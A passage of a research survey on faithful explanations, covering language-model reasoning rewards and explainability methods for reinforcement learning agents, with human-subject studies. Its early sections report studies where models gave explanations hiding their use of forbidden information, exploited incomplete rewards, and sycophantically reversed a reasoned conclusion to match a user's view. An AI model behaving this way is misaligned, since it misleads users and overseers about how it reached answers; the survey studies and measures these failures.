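The legibility tax may arise because the same text has to help the model find the answer and help a reader check it. Kim and Lee (2026) split these tasks between two models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost points for a convincing translation, which discouraged it from making errors look plausible.

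The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems and the translator on 56.9%, but an ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee attribute a much smaller gap to the original experiment, 60% against 80%, so the ordinary game may have been a weak baseline here. They note that it didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which could account for part of the gap.

The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily. They call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which was true of 99.8% of translations. This is much weaker than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning, since a translator could replace every step and keep the answer.

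*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that most later work also uses these games for training. It describes one exception, by Amit and colleagues (2025), in which the model must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier each time it gives an answer.

### Rewarding a link between reasoning and answer

A reward can also target the connection between the reasoning and the answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, introduced CE-PO, which scores three links: from the prompt to the reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and directly from the prompt to the answer. For a link from text A to text B, they calculate how sensitive B's probability is to small changes in A:

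$$J_{AB} = \frac{\partial \log P(B)}{\partial E(A)}$$

E(A) is the table of numbers that represents A's tokens inside the model. The raw sensitivity also depends on superficial features such as length and formatting. To estimate their influence, CE-PO shuffles A's tokens, which destroys the meaning but keeps the length and vocabulary, and measures the sensitivity again. It then removes the main patterns in the second measurement from the first.

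The link's score S is the share of the remaining sensitivity that lies along its strongest direction, a number between 0 and 1. The full reward combines the three scores with r, a measure of how similar the answer is to the correct one:

$$R = \big(0.7\, r^{p} + 0.1\, S_1^{p} + 0.1\, S_2^{p} + 0.1\, S_3^{p}\big)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 0.2$$

A small p makes it hard for a good answer to compensate for weak links. If r is 0.9 and all three link scores are 0.01, a weighted average would be 0.63, but this formula gives 0.34.

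Wang and colleagues trained five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on maths, causal reasoning, law and logic. For each model, the better version of CE-PO was on average 2.2 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best alternative without the link scores. So this reward did not reduce accuracy (a "legibility tax"), at least on these tests.

The reward was easy to exploit when it was incomplete. Without the shuffling step, one model's responses grew until they reached the length limit. In another model, removing any one of the three link scores cut average accuracy from 50.7% to between 28% and 32%, below the model's accuracy of 43.6% before training.

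The evidence that CE-PO makes reasoning more faithful is weaker. In a sample of 1,000 responses, link scores were higher when another language model judged the answer and reasoning to be correct and consistent, but a correct answer can still come with an invented explanation. The score also measures how concentrated the sensitivity is, not how large. Multiplying every sensitivity by 0.01 would leave S unchanged, so an answer that barely depends on the reasoning could still score well. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people found the reasoning easier to follow.

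### When the reward favours a good appearance

The main objection to rewarding explanations is that a grader who sees only the text can reward only how the explanation looks. If a flattering account scores higher than an honest one, training favours the flattering one. More generally, training a model to change its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

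Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, measured this effect in two settings. In the first, a model received an algebra problem, a "maths book" containing the solution, and an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In the second, it had to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, without relying on gender stereotypes. The researchers removed the solution or replaced the profession with a neutral word, then checked whether the answer changed. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention using the forbidden information, even though the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when that information was present.

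Reward models (networks trained to imitate human preferences) gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the book and lower scores to those that mentioned using it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 75.2% to 93.6% but lowered the share of responses that mentioned using the book from 2.7% to 1.7%.

Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. They also tried a remedy for responses whose answer changed when the forbidden information was removed. Before the reward model scored such a response, they added a sentence admitting that it used the information, so that the reward model could penalise the hidden violation. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations when the model always chose its most likely next token. For the version of the remedy shown here, they added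 the sentence only if the original answer was the correct or stereotypical one and the answer without the forbidden information wasn't.

| Setting and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, smaller | 24.8 | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| Algebra, larger | 24.8 | 27.2 | 23.6 |
| Pronouns, smaller | 13.7 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| Pronouns, larger | 13.7 | 20.8 | 12.3 |

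The ordinary reward clearly made explanations less faithful in only one of these four cases, so the damage depends on the reward model and the task. The remedy helped in all four, but it was less effective on algebra when the team took the majority answer from 16 responses. With the larger reward model, the unfaithful share rose from 27.2% to 33.9% under the ordinary reward and was still 32.5% with the remedy. The remedy and the final measure use the same kind of test, so the results don't show that the explanations became more faithful in ways this test doesn't measure.

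### Rewarding explanations that predict

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy suggests a broader reply to the objection, which is to reward an explanation for passing a test whose result doesn't depend on how the explanation looks. One such test is whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's answer to an altered question. This test applies simulatability to explanations, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model.

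Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second language model, the simulator, read the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was right:

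$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the simulator's prediction matches the model's actual answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward only encouraged the model to mention the cue in its reasoning when the cue had changed the answer, and to leave it out otherwise, so the model could go on deferring to professors. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and mentioned the suggestion without saying that it was decisive. After training, the model concluded in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's answer.

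Hase and Potts measured success with the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detected a cue's influence when there was one, and how often it correctly found none. A simulator that always detected an influence would score 0. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy on the questions typically changed by at most 1 or 2 points.

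The gains were much smaller without planted cues. When another model wrote the altered questions, such as by changing "most" to "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, accuracy improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because the reasoning was more informative. Training on planted cues also didn't carry over to these general questions.

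Even among planted cues, the increase depended on the type of cue. For another model, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argued against one, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect.

The most effective way to use this reward for planted cues was to have the model rewrite its own unfaithful reasoning until the simulator predicted correctly, then train it on the result. This reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to do the same. Rewriting also did better on unfamiliar cues, scoring 81% compared with about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it about the same length.

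### Rewarding accurate rules about behaviour

An explanation can also describe a general habit instead of a single answer. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model to describe its behaviour and, in a separate prompt, to give an example of that behaviour. They rewarded the model when the two agreed. Training could change the description, the behaviour or both.

The first test used imaginary coins with different biases. The model had learned to generate flips for each coin but often couldn't state the coin's chance of heads. The reward was the log-probability of its flips under the chance it stated. For ten flips with seven heads, stating 0.7 scores 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 = −6.1, while stating 0.5 scores −6.9. On coins left out of this training, the R² between stated and actual behaviour rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Training the model directly on the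 correct biases of other coins gave an R² of 0.62.

In the second test, the model had to give rules for which requests it would refuse. Another language model, acting as an auditor, used these rules to predict which of 400 borderline requests the model would refuse, and to write new requests that the model should refuse according to the rules. The first results column below gives the improvement in the auditor's predictions as a share of the largest possible improvement. For example, going from 70% to 94% correct would score 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. A negative number means the rules made predictions worse.

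| What training changed | Improvement in predictions | New requests refused as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| The rules | 0.81 | 92% |
| The rules and the behaviour | 0.66 | 91% |
| The behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |

Changing only the behaviour made the model safer but left its rules too vague to be useful. Attempts to elicit harmful responses succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points of the original in every version.

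A model can also exploit this reward by saying that it refuses everything and then doing so, which makes it perfectly consistent, like a lander that never fires its engines. In early attempts, models often settled on the rule "be safe" for every situation, which may be true but predicts little. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions, penalised needless refusals, and used several judges with different ethical views, who would probably disagree about how to apply a vague rule. These measures worked less well with a second model that rarely refused anything, because its training examples contained too few refusals to test the rules.

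### Beyond planted cues

Planted cues and refusals are convenient to test because the researcher knows what to look for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find its causes. One model misread a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the team renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had suggested a range that the code didn't implement.

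Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict, with a yes or no, whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, prompts from a different source, and planted cues not used in this training. This is the best evidence so far that training on tests of prediction can generalise to situations not seen in training.

However, answering yes or no about a suggested edit is easier than identifying the cause. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, the results were weaker and mixed. Their tests also check only claims about behaviour. A model could correctly predict that renaming the inputs would fix its error without describing the computation that caused the error.

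## How do these losses compare with explaining a finished agent?

Karvonen and colleagues were experimenting on a finished model when they renamed a function's inputs and the model's error disappeared. Post-hoc explanations of reinforcement learning agents also start with a finished agent. An engineer tests which inputs affect it, copies its policy into a readable form, or picks out parts of its behaviour to study.

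### What saliency maps can support

Saliency maps are a popular way to see which inputs matter. Gradient and perturbation maps, the older methods that Yang and colleagues compared with RL-in-RL, work on single pixels or small blurred regions. An object map shows how the Q-values change when a whole object, such as an enemy, is painted over with the background colour.

In a pool of 90 papers, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*) found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps as evidence. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

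They then tested three typical claims using versions of Atari games whose state they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap in the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. A saliency map highlighted the area around the gap, which fits the popular claim that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. If that were true, the highlight should move with the gap. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew weaker in some positions and stronger in others. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original highlight.

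In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The tests also failed to support a third claim, that enemies become more salient as they approach, because moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

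These results count more against the explanations drawn from the saliency maps than against the maps themselves. The Amidar agent did depend on the score, as its lower reward shows, so the map correctly revealed an unexpected dependence. But it couldn't show which changes to the score would lower the reward. The Breakout agent may respond to gaps only where it usually makes them, in which case the map was accurate and "aiming at tunnels" was the wrong description. The tests also covered only two games and one learning algorithm. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

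Later work has followed that advice. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, which gives one number per object instead of a heatmap. They compute these numbers on a fixed set of images throughout training, so any change must come from the agent's weights, not an object's size or colour. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat key results with other saliency methods and check the maps against behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. They found agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) takes another approach, training a better map. Its method, VisionMask, learns a separate map for each action and scored higher on faithfulness than five earlier methods in six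 environments.

These scores can't be checked against the truth, because nobody knows the true reason for a deep network's choice. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, are building a system where explanations can be checked. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradient methods can run on it, and it reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games exactly. Researchers can therefore compare an explanation of a pixel with the console's known workings. So far the team has shown only that this is feasible, with a demonstration on the path from joystick to screen. Explaining the console correctly would be an encouraging result for a method, but it wouldn't guarantee that the method can explain a trained agent.

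### Copying a network into a tree

*Distillation* trains a simple model to imitate a complex one. The best-known version for reinforcement learning is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to produce decision trees:

1. Let the network play, and record each state and the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
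3. Let the tree play, and ask the network what it would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add the answers to the records and fit a new tree. Repeat, and keep the best tree.

Step 3 matters because a tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches states the network never visited. Without the network's outputs for those states to learn from, the tree's first mistake leads to more.

VIPER also samples some states more often than others, using the weight:

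$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

When a lander is high above the pad, its best and worst actions might differ by 3 points, but just before touchdown they might differ by 150. VIPER would sample the state near touchdown 50 times as often, so a small tree uses its few questions where a mistake loses a lot of reward. On a version of Atari Pong that gives positions and speeds instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER, the older method it builds on, needed 7,967.

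The weighting exposes a problem with judging a tree by how often it agrees with the network, as *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) does. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy differs from its teacher at a single step and earns no reward, while another differs at almost every step and earns nearly all of it. Neither frequent agreement nor a similar return guarantees the other.

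Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measured the gap in return on ten tasks, with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Six of the results are:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |

The trees performed about as well as their teachers on simple tasks and lost about half the return on the two hardest robots. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the lander tree beat its teacher because simplifying an overfitted network helped it generalise. But the tree is a worse explanation of that network, because it must be making different decisions to land so much more successfully.

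Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. These policies almost always matched the original networks on classic control tasks but did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers. No form was best on every task. A tree offered the best balance of size and return on Pong, while a tiny network did on the lander.

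A tree can also have faults that its teacher lacks. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified Pong into a tree of 31 nodes, and both played perfectly in testing. A program that checks logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle wobbles and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, so an engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly reported that the network had this fault. If the tree replaces the network, the fault is real and the engineer can repair it. Bastani and colleagues did so by adding one question at the top of the tree, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

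Replacing the network with the tree therefore removes the question of fidelity, but the tree must still be small enough to read. The multi-agent study's trees have about 1,800 questions per agent at a depth of 15, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's deep trees as too large to read. Limiting the copy's size may not work, because a small tree can waste its limited capacity imitating details of a complex policy, as *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out.

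Ringer and Tokic shrink the tree after distillation instead. Their method removes the questions that the agent reaches least often, tests the smaller tree in the game and undoes the cut if the return drops too far. On the continuous-throttle lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves averaged 236 points and a pruned one with 32 leaves averaged 206, although returns varied by more than 90 points in both cases. The trees that Marton and colleagues trained directly couldn't land the lander. The two studies used different training set-ups, but together they suggest that distilling a good agent into a tree is easier than training a tree directly.

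### Dividing the credit among inputs

A tree describes the whole policy. *Shapley values* explain one output by dividing it among the inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it splits the winnings of a team among its players. With n players in a set F, and v(C) as the amount that a group C would win without the others, player i receives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

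This is the average amount that player i adds when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Suppose a lander's probability of firing its main engine is 0.3 with no information about its state, 0.5 given only its height, 0.6 given only its speed, and 0.9 given both. Height adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its share is 0.25. Speed adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its share is 0.35. The shares add up to 0.6, the rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

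Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier work often left unclear which output it was dividing among the inputs. Their framework, SVERL, separates the agent's behaviour (the chance of an action), its outcomes (such as the reward it collects) and its predictions of those outcomes. An input can affect these differently; in an actor-critic agent, for example, it might raise the critic's estimate without changing what the actor does.

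Shapley values are the only way to divide the output among the inputs that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving no credit to an input that never changes the output. However, the shares for the same agent can differ depending on how the method hides an input. One option is to replace a hidden speed with values drawn independently of the height, but that can mean running the network on states that never occur, such as a lander resting on the pad at full speed. Another is to use only speeds that occur together with the visible inputs.

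The number of groups doubles with each added input. The lander's eight inputs form 256 groups, which is manageable, but an image has thousands of pixels and requires an approximation. A list of shares also covers only one state. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) object that such local explanations don't let people predict what the agent will do in other states.

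### Choosing which behaviour to show

Some methods explain an agent by showing what it does. A person can't watch thousands of episodes, so HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, selects the important moments and plays a short clip around each. It measures a state's importance by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value, the same quantity that VIPER uses as a weight. For the lander, it would skip the long drift at the top of the screen and show the last seconds above the pad. The clips accurately show what the agent did, but they can give a lopsided picture of how it usually behaves, and the viewer has to infer why it acted that way.

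*TREX* tries to measure what each habit contributes when an agent has two objectives. The method records the agent's episodes, cuts them into pieces of 20 steps and groups similar pieces into clusters. It then trains one stand-in policy on all the recordings and further policies on recordings with one cluster removed. If removing a cluster raises one objective and lowers the other, the habit probably matters to the trade-off. For a half-cheetah robot told to value speed and energy saving equally, the returns were:

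| Recordings used | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Clips from cluster 0 show short, slow hops, and clips from clusters 1 and 2 show longer, faster strides. This fits the results for clusters 0 and 2, but it fits cluster 1 less well, because removing fast strides should not have made the robot faster unless the strides in cluster 2 were faster still. Another weakness is that the stand-in policy scored 1,781 for speed, about 10% below the real agent's 1,975, before the team removed anything. When the user preferred speed, no removal changed either objective by more than 5%, which is too little to interpret with confidence.

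### The five points compared

The table sets these methods beside the training-time ones.

| Method | Question answered | Faithfulness | Access needed | Computing cost | Use on a deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Which rewards favour this action? | The sum sets the choice, but single values can be wrong | Training run and reward components | Extra heads, slower training | After retraining |
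| Forecast heads | What does the agent expect? | High if the choice uses the forecast, lower if the head only observes | Training run or further experience | Extra outputs or networks | Observing heads only |
| Rewards for predictable or simple behaviour | What will it do next? | No separate explanation to check, except where the policy is a tree | Training run | A new training run | After retraining |
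| Saliency maps | Which pixels affect the output? | Good for pixels, poor for the stories people add | Weights, or outputs for altered images | Low per image | Yes |
| Distillation | What simple rule resembles the policy? | Measurable, and worse on hard tasks | Answers from the agent, usually a simulator | Repeated play and fitting | Yes |
| Shapley values | How much does each input contribute? | Exact for a stated question, if computed in full | Outputs and typical states | Doubles with each input | Yes |
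| HIGHLIGHTS | What does it do when the stakes are high? | Real behaviour, no reasons | Q-values and recordings | Low | Yes |
| *TREX* | Which habits drive a trade-off? | Limited by the stand-in policy | Recordings with separate rewards | One new policy per cluster | Yes |

Some methods may need more access to the agent than is available. VIPER has to query the agent's network throughout, which is impossible if a company has kept only its logs. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) instead distills a linear policy from a fixed set of recordings. Its motivating case is a trading agent, whose profit depends mostly on a few moments, so the method also gives more weight to the choices that affect the outcome most. The recordings must include the agent's value estimates for every action, which an ordinary log may not contain.

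### The case for each side

The best argument for training-time methods is that some information is lost once training ends, such as how much each reward component contributes to a Q-value or which route the agent expected to take. Simulated flights of a trained lander show how much reward it gets from each component, but they can't distinguish an agent that fires its engine because it wrongly predicts a crash from one that fires for a good reason.

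Training-time methods can also tie the explanation to the decision. In Amidar, the agent's results changed while the saliency map stayed almost the same. But when an agent acts on the sum of its component Q-values, its decision can't change unless at least one of those values does. If the lander switches from firing to waiting, for example, at least one bar on the chart must have changed. This link covers only the last step of the computation.

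An equally strong argument for post-hoc methods is that designers can split the reward only into parts they have thought of. Nobody would have given Amidar a reward component for reading the scoreboard. A saliency map drew attention to the scoreboard, and an experiment confirmed that it mattered. A chart of rewards for territory and survival would have shown sensible values throughout, even if the agent had calculated them from the score.

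Post-hoc methods also don't change the agent. An operator who has already tested and approved a controller doesn't have to test a new one, and a poor explanation can't reduce the controller's return. The operator can try several methods on the same agent and see whether their explanations agree, while a team that trained with the wrong components has to retrain.

### Mixing the two

The two approaches overlap. An engineer can retrain a finished agent with new heads, as temporal reward decomposition does, or use a reward-based loss to train a mask for a frozen agent, as RL-in-RL does. *TREX* explains a finished agent by training new agents. Beylier and colleagues use a post-hoc tool, but it needs copies of the agent saved throughout training.

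Some researchers turn one kind of explanation into another. Li and colleagues compute Shapley values for a finished cartpole agent, group the states by these values and fit a line between the groups. The resulting policy pushes left or right depending on one weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. It performed about as well as the original network on that small task. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent into a tree, then uses a language model to put the tree's explanation of a decision into words. Each conversion makes the explanation easier to use but can also introduce a mismatch with the agent.

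Combinations that still explain the original agent avoid some of that drift. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* pairs selected clips with component values, so a viewer sees both what the agent did and which rewards it expected. Shapley values also work well with reward decomposition, because the Shapley values for a sum equal the sum of the Shapley values for its parts. An engineer could therefore divide each of the lander's component Q-values among its eight inputs, and the results would still add up to the explanation of the total. It would be reassuring if the crash component's value came mostly from speed, whereas a value that came mostly from horizontal position would suggest that the lander had learned where crashes happened in training instead of what causes them.

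## Do the explanations help people?

An explanation can make people feel well informed without helping them do anything better. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticizes the common practice of judging explanations by asking people how confident or satisfied they feel. It recommends testing whether people can use the explanation, for example to predict the agent's next action or identify its goal. Reward bars, charts of an agent's component Q-values, have helped non-experts work out what an agent values. The evidence that they help people predict single actions or find faults is weaker.

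### Four groups and fourteen decisions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports the most detailed experiment, which Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) later analysed at greater length in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. The participants were 124 students at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. Each student spent about two hours in a lab studying an agent that played a simple strategy game.

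The agent controls a tank with objects in the four quadrants around it, such as enemy forts and friendly cities. At each decision, it must attack one of these objects. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. Its Q-value has six components, including one for damaging enemy forts and one for destroying friendly forts.

The control group saw only the game, the agent's choices and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the tank would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so the predictions measure what they had learned from earlier decisions rather than how well they could read the current explanation. At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made its decisions.

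### Describing the agent

The researchers scored each description against four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer insights and subtracted a few for mistakes.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. Anderson and colleagues published box plots instead of average scores, but their statistical table implies a gap of about 23 points between the two groups' averages. Scores within these groups varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. When the team pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

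Reward bars and saliency maps drew people's attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted large losses from hitting its allies, even for many actions that attacked an enemy, although once trained, it never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. The cause was the learning algorithm, Sarsa, which Juozapaitis and colleagues had criticised for including random exploratory moves in its values. Some of those moves had hit allies during training.

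Eight participants noticed this unwarranted fear, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, that would happen less than 1% of the time. But only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars noticed the fear. Most looked at the evidence for the fault 14 times and didn't mention it when they described the agent.

### Predicting the next attack

No group was consistently best at predicting the agent, and nobody's predictions improved over the session. Accuracy ranged from nearly 100% when there was only one enemy to below the 25% expected from random guessing when the agent did something counterintuitive.

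On three decisions, the control group was the most accurate and the group with both explanations was the least accurate. On one of these, a control participant correctly chose the weakest enemy simply because it was the weakest. People with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health and the targets' health and allegiance, which led them to the wrong answer.

Reward bars seemed to help at the three decisions that involved enemy tanks. The agent ignored an enemy tank unless it was the only enemy, and none of the six bars was for tanks. People without the bars often expected the agent to protect a friendly city from the tank. Still, 77% of all participants were wrong at one of these decisions. At a decision without a tank, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, possibly because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps would have shown.

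The explanations also took effort to use. People with reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people with only saliency maps. The group with both took longer at every decision than the extra times for the two explanations, added together, would predict. It also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. This group could look at up to four times as many saliency maps as the saliency-only group, so some of the overload may come from the number of charts rather than from combining two kinds of explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they want one.

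### Working out what an agent values

Reward bars have done better when people are asked what the agent prioritizes. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon's team trained agents with different priorities in two environments. Four agents drove on a highway, and each was rewarded differently for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Three played Ms. Pac-Man and favored ordinary pills, power pills or ghosts. Participants saw several scenes for each agent, then compared pairs of its rewards and said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it had no preference.

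After screening, 127 people took part in the highway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. The team divided each study's participants into four groups, varying whether they saw reward bars and whether the scenes were high-stakes moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or a random sample of the agent's experience.

Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people without reward bars. Adding it to reward bars made no significant difference overall, though it may help people compare rewards of similar size. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with both aids ranked these correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars with random scenes and 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that combining the aids helps.

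The comparison has some weaknesses. The groups differed in more than the reward bars, because people with the bars saw still images and people without them saw short videos. The task also suits the bars unusually well, since someone who sees that the ghost bar is tallest can answer that the agent favors ghosts with little understanding of the agent. In Pac-Man, the team decided which answers were correct partly from the agents' Q-values, the same numbers the bars display.

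That last point matters because the agents used Hybrid Reward Architecture, whose component values Juozapaitis and colleagues had found inaccurate. The study shows that people can read the bars, but it can't establish whether the bars were accurate.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combined reward bars with a video showing what happens after the agent's choice alongside what would have happened after its second-best action. Participants again judged which of two rewards each of three highway-driving agents prioritized. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw all three types other than the plain clips.

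| Shown to participants | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clips | 31% | – |
| Comparison videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part in both studies. In the second study, the combination was always shown last, so practice could have helped, but the first study doesn't have that problem. The gain was largest for an agent whose two main rewards tended to occur together. It changed lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so a video or chart alone could easily mislead people.

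### Naming the danger

Reward bars require people to interpret numbers. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the numbers into a sentence. They train an *influence predictor* for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object, alongside the agent. Each predictor learns from the agent's own experience but has no say in what the agent does, so it can't reduce the return. Its target is:

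$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

Here r_c is the reward from source c. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so the predictor measures how strongly a source affects a state, for good or bad. In the grid experiment, stepping onto a dangerous object gave a reward of −1, and the predictors' γ was 0.5. If the predictors learn perfectly, the object's influence is 1 on a square next to it, 0.5 on a square two moves away, and 0.25 on a square three moves away.

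The formula takes a maximum, so the predictor's output corresponds to an agent that heads straight for the danger. It therefore measures how close the danger is, not how likely the agent is to run into it. This is still useful for comparing two routes, but unlike a belief map, it doesn't forecast the agent's behaviour.

When a user asks why the agent didn't go the other way, the system simulates both routes and averages each predictor's output along each route. It then fills in a sentence, such as one saying that the lower route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles and the upper route feels safer.

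Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people in an online study with 81 participants, who watched an agent cross a room to a green goal and predicted whether it would go up or down. After each participant's first guess, the software made the objects along the guessed route dangerous, so everyone guessed wrong and received an explanation of the mistake. The next two rounds kept the same dangerous objects and tested what participants had learned.

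| Explanation | People | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence from influence predictors | 21 | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 21 | 67% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 19 | 63% |
| None | 20 | 55% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. The gap between influence predictors and Q-values comes down to four people.

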